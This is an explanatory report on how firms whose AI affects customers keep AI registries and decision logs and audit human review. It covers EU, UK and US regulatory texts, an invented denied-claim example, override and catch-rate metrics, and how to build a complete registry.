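# AI registries, decision logs and random audits of human review in firms whose AI affects customers

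## What the registry, the decision log and the review audit each record

An artificial intelligence (AI) registry, a decision log and an audit of human review are three ways for a firm to keep track of AI that affects its customers. Insurers use such AI to recommend whether to pay a claim, and banks use it to recommend whether to grant a loan. Often an employee, called the reviewer, can accept or change the recommendation before it takes effect. Changing it is called an override.

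The registry is a maintained list of the AI systems the firm uses, with the purpose, owner, risk and status of each. The firm can use it to see which systems affect customers. The decision log records, for each decision, the inputs, the AI's output, what the reviewer did and what the customer received, so the firm can find out what happened in a given case. To measure whether reviewers catch the AI's errors, which neither record was built to do, the firm needs an audit. This is usually a random re-review, in which an auditor independent of the reviewer decides a random sample of finished cases again.

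Supervisors already ask for information that no single one of these records holds. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) advises insurers to have evidence ready of which AI systems they use, which decisions those systems affect, who is accountable for them and how the controls work in practice. The article covers an August 2026 meeting of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state insurance regulators coordinate.

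### How AI takes part in a decision

"The firm uses AI on claims" can mean a program that looks up the weather on the day of a storm, or a program that refuses payment. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a draft set of questions for insurance examiners, separates three roles:

- **Support**: the system provides information but does not suggest a decision or action.
- **Augmentation**: the system suggests an answer to, or advises, a person who is making the decision.
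- **Automation**: the system works without human intervention.

The draft treats models that augment or automate decisions about consumers as having "direct consumer impact", and examiners ask for a count of those models. The count leaves out any tool that a firm labels as support. Some tools are hard to classify as either support or augmentation. For example, a claims screen that displays a fraud score from 0 to 100 and no advice is support, judged by its output. But if staff refuse nearly every claim that scores above 80, they are treating the score as a recommendation, and it is safer to classify the tool by how staff use it.

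Securities regulators, by contrast, start with how far the AI can act without a person. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) reports that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) issued a non-binding toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. A bulletin on Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four levels of human involvement. The right-hand column below follows from the definitions but is not IOSCO's.

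| Level | What the AI can do | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act alone on any output; the person uses the output or ignores it | The AI's output has no effect |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts on a recommendation only if a person approves | The case waits |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts on a recommendation unless a person disapproves | The recommendation takes effect |
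| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without human involvement | The recommendation takes effect |

The insurance and securities terms do not match exactly. Support corresponds to human-in-control, and automation to human-out-of-the-loop. Augmentation could be human-in-control or human-in-the-loop, depending on whether a person decides with the AI's advice or approves a decision that the system then carries out. Human-on-the-loop has no obvious equivalent among the insurance terms. A person can step in, so "without human intervention" seems wrong, but thousands of decisions may go through without anyone looking at them. A firm that files such a system under augmentation gives the impression that someone approved each case, so both labels are worth recording in the registry.

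The level of human oversight also affects how much a log entry reveals about the review. Where a human-in-the-loop system is working as designed, an acceptance means that the reviewer at least pressed a button. Under human-on-the-loop, a reviewer who studied the case and agreed leaves the same trace as one who was away, unless the firm records the difference.

The level of human oversight can also vary within one system. In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board, a global standard setter for finance, published guidance on AI agents, which plan and execute tasks with limited human oversight. The Board advised firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. For example, an insurer could let an agent pay a $300 claim by itself but require human approval for a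 $30,000 claim. The registry would then record the rule, and the log would have to show which level applied to each claim.

All of these labels describe a design, and any of them can apply even when the person in the loop cannot do the job. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, directed its examiners in November 2026 to consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). IOSCO also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Because of this bias, even a reviewer with full authority and a complete file may approve the AI's errors.

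### One denied claim in three records

An invented insurer handles 120,000 household claims a year. An AI system reads each file and recommends paying or denying the claim. One of 20 reviewers must accept or override each recommendation before any decision takes effect, and each reviewer handles 500 cases a month. Insurance regulators would say that the system "augments", and IOSCO would call it "human-in-the-loop". The insurer can see from its own log that reviewers override 3% of the recommendations, but it does not know that the AI's recommendation is wrong in 4% of cases.

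One customer claims for a kitchen floor ruined by water. The policy covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks, and the file contains a plumber's invoice for replacing a pipe that had split open. The AI recommends denial, giving a slow leak as the reason. The reviewer accepts the recommendation, and the customer receives a denial letter.

The registry entry for the system is older than the claim and contains nothing about this customer. It gives the system's name and version, its purpose (recommending payment or denial on household claims), its owner (the head of claims), a high risk rating, the status "in use" and the two labels for human involvement. In its draft supplement, NAIC asks insurers for a similar list of models, with each model's name, how the company uses it, the wider use case, the business area, the level of risk before any controls, and the effects on consumers and on the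 company's finances. The staff summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* describes this explicit request as the most notable of several such additions. In these documents, a model is a component of a system, so the claims system might contain one model that reads photographs and another that reads invoices. When the customer complains, the entry is enough to establish that an AI took part in decisions of this type and to identify who is responsible for it.

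The log entry covers only this claim. It holds the documents that the AI received, its recommendation and stated reason, the version that produced them, the reviewer's name, the action "accepted", the time, and a copy of the letter. The chief executive of an AI vendor, writing in Coverager, proposes a similar record for claims letters that an AI drafts: the claim information and policy documents supplied to the system, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the final letter. That author has a product to sell, but the list is sensible, because someone new to the case can retrace it from those items. For the kitchen floor, the entry shows that the plumber's invoice was in the file when the AI made its recommendation and when the reviewer accepted it. It doesn't show whether the reviewer read the invoice or whether the denial was sound, since the action would be recorded as "accepted" either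 way.

Some weeks later the claim turns up in the audit's random sample. The auditor gets the file as it stood on the day of the decision, with the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's action hidden, reads the invoice and decides that the insurer should have paid. This becomes the reference decision, the one that the audit treats as correct when it scores the AI and the reviewer. Set beside the log entry, it yields a finding that was in neither the registry nor the log: the AI was wrong and the reviewer let the error through. (The auditor could be mistaken too. A reference decision is a careful second judgment, and its quality limits the quality of the audit.)

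Take away any of the three and the finding either disappears or becomes much less useful.

Without the registry, the decision log and the audit can miss whole groups of customers. Suppose the insurer also runs a small program that closes claims with incomplete paperwork before they reach the main system, and nobody has registered it. Nobody would think to log its decisions either, so an auditor who samples from the log would never draw one of its cases. Audit results might be excellent for the claims covered while the program turns other customers away and nobody checks those decisions.

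Without the log, the auditor could still conclude that the insurer should have paid for the kitchen floor, but could not tell whether the reviewer had accepted the AI's recommendation to deny the claim or overridden its recommendation to pay. The auditor therefore would not know whether reviewers should question the AI more or less. The auditor also could not tell what information the reviewer had. If the plumber's invoice had arrived a week after the denial, the decision might have been reasonable at the time, and the fault would lie with whoever failed to reopen the claim. The log is also useful because an audit covers only a sample of claims, and most customers who complain will have claims outside it.

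The registry lists all of the insurer's AI systems and the decision log records the full history of every claim, but without the review audit the insurer can't tell an error from a correct decision.

### Four rates on a two-by-two table

Once reference decisions exist, every audited case falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of cases in each.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
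|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | *A*: a correct decision stands | *B*: a false override; the customer gets a wrong decision |
| **AI wrong** | *C*: a missed error; the customer gets a wrong decision | *D*: a caught error; the customer gets a correct decision |

The claim for the kitchen floor belongs in cell *C*. Writing *N* for all the cases together, four rates follow:

- **Override rate** = (*B* + *D*) / *N*, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer overrides the AI.
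- **Catch rate** = *D* / (*C* + *D*), the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct.
- **False override rate** = *B* / (*A* + *B*), the share of the AI's correct recommendations that reviewers change to a wrong decision.
- **Final error rate** = (*B* + *C*) / *N*, the share of decisions that are wrong after human review.

These rates have different denominators, which people easily mix up when quoting them. A catch rate of 50% means that reviewers corrected half of the AI's errors, not that half of all decisions needed correcting or that half of all overrides were right.

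The table works for a choice between paying and denying, where overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. This isn't true of amounts of money. If the AI recommends $2,000, the reviewer changes this to $3,000 and the reference decision is $5,000, the reviewer has overridden the error without correcting it. Such a case counts towards the override rate and the final error rate, but not as a catch. An audit of amounts therefore has to split cell *D* in two and set in advance how close to the reference decision an amount must be to count as correct.

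The catch rate should not be reported alone, because a reviewer who overrides every recommendation catches every error but also overturns every correct recommendation. Customers experience the final error rate, which is usefully compared with the error rate of the AI by itself, (*C* + *D*) / *N*. The AI's error rate minus the final error rate is (*D* − *B*) / *N*. This is the reduction in errors from human review, and it is negative if reviewers make more bad overrides than good ones.

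The log supplies the column totals, which are how many recommendations reviewers accepted and how many they overrode. It cannot supply the row totals, because the split between "AI right" and "AI wrong" depends on reference decisions. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that this later draft of the supplement includes a question on whether an insurer can use measures such as override and escalation rates to show that its human review works. (A reviewer escalates a case by passing it to someone more senior.) Both rates come from the columns. They are useful evidence that reviewers sometimes disagree with the AI, since a reviewer who never overrides anything may not be reviewing, but they don't show whether reviewers disagree in the right cases.

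At the invented insurer, the log would show the same 3% override rate whether reviewers changed only wrong recommendations or changed only correct ones and let every error pass.

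## What laws and supervisors ask firms to keep

Laws already in force in the EU and the UK require human review to be real but set no measure of whether it works. The EU has also passed rules on logs, but they do not apply until December 2027. The questions that come closest to covering whether reviewers catch errors are in a self-assessment checklist and a draft questionnaire for insurance examiners, neither of which is law.

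### Automated decisions in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when a firm can leave a decision about a person entirely to software. The limits are in Article 22 and apply if the decision has legal consequences for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it or the customer has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the customer can also give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

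Human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives firms a legal reason to claim that their reviewers do real work. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and not just a token gesture. If a reviewer approves every score without considering it, the decisions still fall under Article 22.

The EU's Court of Justice broadened the article's reach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the bank that uses it "draws strongly" on it. The fraud score described earlier, which staff treat as a recommendation, raises the same issue.

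Article 22 of the GDPR does not require firms to keep a registry or a decision log. But related articles entitle customers to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that firms must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo reports that three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply such an explanation. A firm that had kept no record of the decision would find it hard to produce one.

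The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced Article 22, and firms may make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell customers about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy.

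These duties apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's main test of meaningful involvement is whether a person has real influence over the decision before it is applied, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

The reviewer of the kitchen floor claim acted before the denial letter went out and could have overridden the AI, so the review met the requirements for timing and authority. The reviewer would have lacked discretion if a manager had told staff to override only for arithmetic mistakes, and competence if they had never learned to tell a burst pipe from a slow leak. The insurer could document all of this with job descriptions, written instructions and training records, and still have no evidence that the reviewer opened the plumber's invoice. The ICO also expects involvement to be active and not a "rubber stamp". This is harder to document,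 and the test includes no number, such as a minimum override rate, for deciding whether involvement was active.

Article 22A is binding, but the ICO's detailed guidance on it is still a draft. The ICO consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is also due, and the guidance will inform it, according to the draft's landing page, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The core of the test is unlikely to disappear, since the ICO's older guidance also rejected token human involvement. The ICO's draft impact assessment mentions evidence that firms apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

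The Financial Conduct Authority added examples of good practice for financial firms on 19 October 2026. Such examples can help a firm judge its own arrangements, but they are not rules.

### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to prescribing records, but its duties on logs and human oversight cover only high-risk systems. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals and those that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. The duties would therefore apply to a bank's lending model, but probably not to the invented insurer's claims system, because household claims are not on the list.

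Four articles matter here:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- **Article 14** requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
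- **Article 26** covers the deployer, the firm that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

A bank that develops its own lending model is both provider and deployer. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit and insurance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I). Both dates are later than the EU first planned.

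The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out two exceptions for financial institutions whose internal governance is already regulated by EU financial services law. They keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires, and following its governance rules counts as monitoring the system. The exceptions don't cover human oversight, so a bank must still assign competent people to it. How the AI Act fits with financial services law is not fully settled. Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the EU's insurance authority warned of overlap and inconsistency between the Act and insurance rules.

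A firm could keep every log that the Act requires and still be unable to reconstruct a human review. Article 12 describes the events to record in general terms, such as those that help to identify risks or monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. The duty to keep logs covers only those that the AI system generates automatically. If a loan officer accepts or overrides a lending model's recommendation in separate software, the system's own log may end at the recommendation.

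The six-month minimum can be too short for an audit. If a firm deletes its logs after six months and audits each year's decisions the following January, it will have no logs for the decisions it made before July.

Article 26 imposes registration duties only on deployers that are public authorities. A private bank that buys its lending model has no such duty, but it could hardly meet the article's other duties without knowing which of its systems are high-risk.

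The Act also does not require a firm to count the errors its reviewers catch. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a supervisor some room to ask for evidence, but none of the four articles defines a measure of effectiveness.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's control points

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its two documents on human oversight are useful to firms because they are much more detailed than the legislation, but neither interprets the law, and the EDPS has no authority over banks or insurers.

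EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets a stricter standard than the ICO's draft. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. These definitions depend on results, whereas the ICO mainly asks what a reviewer is able to do. To meet them, reviewers would at least have to catch more errors (*D* in the two-by-two table) than they introduce (*B*).

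The report takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues:

1. The system gives the operator a means to intervene and override.
2. The operator has the information needed to evaluate the system's decisions.
3. The operator has agency, meaning real freedom to override when appropriate.
4. The operator's intentions fit the role, so that they are trying to prevent harm.

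Two public-sector cases show how review can fail even when staff have the formal power to override. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, so a low override rate there was weak evidence of the algorithm's quality. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, failed the fourth condition because internal targets rewarded volume and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

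The report also recommends a presumption of automation, under which an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. The cautious equivalent for a UK firm unsure whether its review counts as meaningful would be to give customers the safeguards for automated decisions.

In May 2026 the EDPS turned this analysis into a list of controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The left column below summarizes the controls most relevant to human review. The right column is an inference about what a firm would keep if it adopted them.

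| Control point | What the firm would keep |
|---|---|
| Indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and override frequency, with regular reports to management | The figures and the reports |
| A record and analysis of all overrides | Decision log entries, with reasons |
| Internal audits of decision logs, and independent audits that include the operators' role | Audit reports |
| A defined sampling rate for logs, for example 10%, covering different outcomes | The sample and its results |
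| Regular, deliberately introduced anomalies | The accuracy and speed of each response |
| Periodic tests of operators' decisions without the system's support | Test results |
| More than one independent operator for high-stakes decisions | Each operator's decision, and how often they agree |
| Explicit authority to override, and to halt the system without reprisal | Job descriptions and procedures |
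| A maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during oversight | Staffing and caseload records |
| Training on automation bias and on known failures | Training materials and attendance |

The last three rows cover the conditions for good review, and a firm can meet them without learning whether its reviewers catch errors. The error detection rate measures results, but the firm needs reference decisions, or test cases with known errors, to calculate it.

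The checklist's sampling item calls for staff to sample and analyse logs but doesn't specify whether anyone should decide the cases again. An analyst who only confirmed that each entry was complete would pass the kitchen floor claim. The difference also affects the workload. A 10% sample at the invented insurer is 12,000 claims a year. Software could check that many log entries for missing fields, but deciding the claims again at half an hour each would take an auditor 6,000 hours.

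The EDPS says organisations should introduce anomalies to test operators only when doing so will not harm the operators' performance or affect individuals. It also says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, its design is deficient and it should not be in production. By that standard, a firm whose reviewers catch hundreds of errors a month has a deficient system, even if its reviewers are good.

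### What US supervisors ask

US bank regulators rely largely on guidance, which lacks the force of law but influences what examiners look for. Their model-risk guidance of 17 April 2026 leaves out generative and agentic AI. Such guidance mainly concerns whether a model is sound, so it is more relevant to the AI's error rate than to the people who review its work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's November framework, described earlier, is more relevant to those reviewers.

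The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework for state regulators in September 2026, with sample questions, lists of documents to request and examination procedures, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). It is a model for states to use, and the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices of October 2026 are also recommendations. California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology are binding, and their duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

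Insurance regulators have written the most specific questions about human review, in the NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The NAIC describes the supplement's exhibits as optional, meaning that regulators choose whether to use them. It advises regulators to cite their examination or other authority when they request the information, so an insurer that receives the questions during an examination can't assume it may ignore them.

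The questions changed a great deal within a few weeks. Version 5.0, which the NAIC put out for comment in September 2026, told insurers to discuss the uses of AI that directly affect consumers, including "whether there is a human in the loop" and how they find and resolve errors. An insurer could answer the part about the human with a yes. According to Legal 500, version 7.0 has regulators consider three things instead:

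1. whether reviewers have genuine power to change a decision or pass it upwards, and whether the insurer can point to documented overrides;
2. whether reviewers are experienced and qualified enough to judge how well the AI tool performs;
3. whether the design of the review process supports effective oversight, and whether measures such as override and escalation rates can show that it works.

The hypothetical insurer could answer the first question with its job descriptions and its 3% override rate, and the second with staff records. It would be tempted to use the override rate for the third as well, but reviewers who miss every error could still override 3% of decisions. The words "such as" allow a better answer, for example the share of errors reviewers caught, measured by re-reviewing a random sample of decisions.

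The NAIC's adoption of version 7.0 is unconfirmed. NAIC committee minutes from August describe a pilot in 12 states and a goal of adopting the supplement at the Fall National Meeting, held 14 to 17 November. A Legal 500 article dated 18 November still calls version 7.0 a draft and says adoption is planned. Firms should treat it as a draft until the NAIC announces its adoption.

### Where a description is enough and where evidence is needed

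The table compares the texts that deal most directly with records or human review.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Registry | Logs | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | No | Not expressly | Review must be more than a token; no measure |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Binding; ICO guidance in draft | No | Not expressly | Involvement must be meaningful; no measure |
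| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | For deployers, public authorities only | Yes, for at least six months | Overseers must be competent; no measure |
| EDPS checklist | Self-assessment for EU institutions | No | Yes | Error detection rate, introduced anomalies, tests of operators |
| NAIC supplement, version 7.0 | Draft; adoption unconfirmed | Yes | Records of overrides | Measures such as override and escalation rates |

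A firm could meet much of the AI Act's oversight duty by describing who its reviewers are, what training they have and what they may do. The same description would support a claim of meaningful human involvement under EU or UK data protection law, although a regulator or court could check what the reviewers did in practice. The description would be weak evidence if the log showed a reviewer accepting hundreds of recommendations a few seconds apart.

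Version 7.0 deals more openly with the gap between what insurers say they do and what they actually do. Its exhibits pair questions with requests for supporting documents, so that examiners can check what management tells them about human review and other controls. Version 7.0 does not set a standard for how much proof is enough. Several commenters proposed formal frameworks for weighing evidence, but the working group declined to adopt one and referred examiners to their existing handbooks. Two insurers with the same records could therefore face different demands in different states.

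Only the EDPS checklist includes a measure of errors caught, and it does not apply to private firms. A firm that wants to be ready for the stricter questions will have to do more than current law specifies.

### The objection about burden

Insurers' trade associations have objected throughout that regulators request too much in the supplement. In a comment letter to the NAIC on version 2.0, one industry group called for removing Exhibit D, which covers the data that models use. The group described the exhibit as an "overly burdensome manual process" and said some of its items were unclear and very broad. More than 20 comment letters followed on version 6.0 alone.

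The supplement is broad partly because financial examiners share it with market conduct examiners, who look at how insurers treat customers. The drafting group considered that regulators might later split the tool, but chose a single one for the time being because they lacked resources, according to December 2025 minutes circulated by the NAIC (2026). PYMNTS found in *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* that some states made the pilot part of scheduled examinations, while others sent it as an ad hoc questionnaire.

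The regulators made several concessions in version 7.0. Exhibit D now covers only high-risk models. Insurers that already have an AI inventory can first discuss with the examiner whether it can replace Exhibit A, which covers how much AI they use. Regulators may leave out simpler predictive models, such as fixed formulas. The working group also dropped a separate question on agentic AI and one on testing for "proxy relationships", where a model uses a seemingly neutral factor that stands in for something like race.

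They refused other requests. The regulator still decides whether to leave out the simpler models, and insurers must still answer questions about how they discover AI that staff use without approval. Industry groups had complained that those questions could cover routine office tools.

The revision that cut the other material also added the three considerations on human review. The objection is weaker against them, because a firm with a working decision log can produce override and escalation rates with little extra work. Finding out whether the overrides were right takes more work. Deciding 500 claims again would take 250 hours at half an hour per claim, and version 7.0 does not expressly require an insurer to do it.

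## Building the registry and checking that it is complete

An auditor can sample decisions only from systems that the firm knows it has, so the registry comes before the log and the audit. Building one takes six steps: deciding what counts as an AI system, choosing what each entry describes, finding the systems, filling in the fields, assigning a risk tier and an owner, and specifying which events require an update. The firm should then estimate how many systems it has missed, because someone reading the registry can spot blank fields but not missing entries.

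### Deciding what counts as an AI system

NAIC's draft supplement defines an AI system as a machine-based system whose outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, influence decisions. A component of such a system counts as an AI model only if it learns from data. The small program described earlier, which closes household claims with incomplete paperwork, is hard to classify if it follows a fixed rule, such as closing any claim that has had no invoice for 30 days. It then contains no AI model, because it has learned nothing from data, but its output still decides what some customers get.

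A registry used for checking decisions is safest if it covers any software that can change what a customer receives or what a reviewer sees about that customer, even if the software doesn't learn from data. The firm can add a field for the legal definitions each entry meets, and filter by it when a regulator asks only about AI.

Legal definitions of AI are a poor basis for deciding what a registry covers because they change. Officials at the US tax agency described the definition as a moving target, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model (a formula that estimates an outcome from several factors), however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. A firm that removed simple models from its registry when a definition narrowed would have to find them all again if it widened.

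A broad scope can fill the registry with spreadsheets and spelling checkers, which makes the important entries hard to find. Limiting the registry to software that affects customers excludes most office tools, but not all. For example, a tool that summarizes staff meetings is out of scope, but the same tool belongs in the registry if it summarizes phone calls with claimants and the summary goes into the reviewer's file.

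Insurers should not use financial materiality to decide what to register. NAIC lets the regulator or the insurer set a materiality threshold for the supplement, and defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner would see the insurer's financial position differently. A program that wrongly closed 2,000 claims of $300 each would cost customers $600,000, an amount that might barely show in a large insurer's accounts.

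### Choosing the unit of entry

A registry can have one entry per model, per system or per use case. A use case is one job that a system does for one group of customers.

| Unit | What speaks for it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers test and replace models one at a time, so versions and test dates are precise | Which customers the output affects and whether anyone reviews it |
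| System | It matches the contract, the access rights and usually the log | A second use of the same product |
| Use case | The risk, the reviewers and the legal duties depend on the job | A model that several uses share, along with its faults |

The tax agency and its auditor, GAO, disagreed about whether one inventory entry could cover several uses of an AI tool. The agency had built the tool to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units later used it to select returns for audits of suspected noncompliance. A single entry covered all three uses. Agency officials defended the single entry on the grounds that the uses had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries so that the agency could record when each use began, what risks it carried and whether it counted as high-impact under federal guidance.

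The auditors' argument is stronger when a registry supports checks on human review. Staff in one unit might examine every return the tool selects while staff in another accept the whole list. An entry that said "reviewed by a person" would then be true only of the first unit.

The argument is weaker for another entry in the same dispute, which combined a tool that translates code with a chatbot that answers programmers' questions about code. The two tools work independently, and GAO recommended evaluating them separately. But neither makes decisions about taxpayers, so splitting the entry would add little to a registry with this purpose.

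The most practical arrangement is one entry per use case, with identifiers for the system and its models. If the firm finds that a model misreads invoices, it can search for the model's identifier to find every use case that depends on it. Insurers need the identifiers anyway, because NAIC staff revised Exhibit A to distinguish questions about systems from questions about models, and insurers now have to count both.

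Suppose the invented insurer starts using its household claims system, which contains two models, for travel claims too, with a different team of reviewers. It then has one system, two models and two use cases. The travel use needs its own registry entry because audits of household claims would not test the travel team's reviews.

### Finding the systems

The easiest way to find AI systems is to ask department heads what AI they use, but they will report only what they recognize as AI. It helps to give them a list of business areas to go through one by one, such as the 12 in NAIC's Exhibit A, which include marketing, premium quotes, underwriting, claims, customer service and fraud.

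Three further searches depend less on anyone recognizing AI:

- **Customer outcomes.** The registry team lists everything a customer can receive, such as a refusal, a price, a payment or a request for documents. It picks several recent examples of each and traces which software contributed to them. This search would find the program that closes incomplete claims, because the customers received closure letters.
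- **Contracts and payments.** The team searches contracts, invoices and expense claims for software, then asks each supplier whether its product contains AI.
- **Access records.** The IT department lists the programs and agents that have accounts, the data they can read and the actions they can take.

Searching contracts for words such as "AI" is not enough on its own. Procurement officials at the tax agency told GAO that contracts often describe the result the agency wants and not the technology that produces it. An official who had piloted keyword searches still considered them feasible. GAO suggested that procurement staff and the AI governance team agree on the search terms and together review the results most likely to involve AI. As of May 2025, the agency had no plans to review its existing contracts, although it had software that could search their full text.

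### How systems go missing

Outside suppliers provide a large share of UK financial firms' AI. The Bank of England ran a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published the results on 26 October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Third parties supplied 39% of the systems that firms reported and 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

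Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that most of the detailed findings describe only the 105 firms that answered the full survey, not the whole sector. The survey also covers only the AI that firms know about. If firms overlook bought-in AI more often than AI they built themselves, the true share of bought-in AI is above 39%.

A vendor can add AI to a product that the firm already has. Suppose the insurer bought software in 2022 that turns paper invoices into text, and an update in 2026 adds a label reading "possibly inflated". The update involves no new contract, invoice or project, so nothing prompts anyone to register it, but reviewers now see the label on every claim. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of a UK industry group discussing how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often arrive at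 short notice. The FCA recommends that firms consider asking for contractual notice of model updates, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

A firm can also buy a service without realizing that it already includes AI. The tax agency hired the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told GAO they did not know the service used AI. The FCA's examples of good practice apply to AI that firms develop, buy, receive embedded in another system or let staff use to support decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

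Staff tools are a particular problem for human review. A reviewer with a long queue might paste a claim file into a general-purpose chatbot and ask whether the AI's recommendation looks right. The log would show that the reviewer accepted the recommendation, and the firm would believe a person had checked the AI when a second AI had. Blocking chatbots on work computers does not stop reviewers from using them on their phones. An anonymous survey of reviewers, with no penalty for past use, will probably find more of this use.

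Agents, by contrast, may be in the registry with an entry that is out of date. If an agent can only read claims and a manager then lets it pay those under $300, the system moves from augmentation to automation without any change to its software. According to Legal 500, 80% of the full-survey respondents had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, but these figures depend on permissions that a firm can change in an afternoon.

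The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) includes an example of firms registering their agents centrally. A central register is most useful if the firm ties it to access rights, so that the IT department grants an agent a new permission only after the agent's owner has updated its entry. Otherwise the register will go out of date. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, and the survey likewise found stronger controls before launch than after it.

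### Filling in the fields

In its draft supplement, NAIC asks for seven items about each model in Exhibit A's inventory and 15 about each high-risk model in Exhibit C. The table combines them into one entry for the invented insurer's claims system and adds the fields needed to check human review. The items come from version 5.0 of the draft, so an insurer should compare them with the version its regulator sends.

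| Field | Exhibit | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | A, C | Household Claims Adviser 4.2 |
| Use case and purpose | A, C | Recommends paying or denying household claims |
| Business area | A | Claims |
| Model type | C | Generative; one model for photographs, one for documents |
| Start date | C | 2 March 2026 |
| Developer, and whether the insurer can modify the model | C | Outside vendor; the insurer can change settings only |
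| Automate, augment or support | C | Augment |
| Risk level before controls | A, C | High |
| Effect on consumers and main risk | A, C | A customer with a valid claim receives nothing |
| Financial effect, including on statements and controls | A, C | Affects total claims paid and the money set aside for claims |
| Limitations | C | Unreliable on handwritten invoices |
| Testing and monitoring of outputs | C | Vendor's test before launch; monthly check for changes in accuracy |
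| Last model test | C | 14 September 2026 |
| Review for legal compliance | C | Legal team, February 2026 |
| Regulators' actions over the model | C | None |
| Owner | Added | Head of claims, by name |
| Status | Added | In use |
| Level of human oversight | Added | Human-in-the-loop |
| Permissions | Added | Can read claim files and write a recommendation; cannot pay or send letters |
| Location of the logs | Added | Model's log with the vendor; reviewers' actions in the claims software |
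| Reviewers | Added | 20 claims staff, each with 500 cases a month; can override any recommendation |
| Last test of human review | Added | None; first random re-review due in January 2027 |

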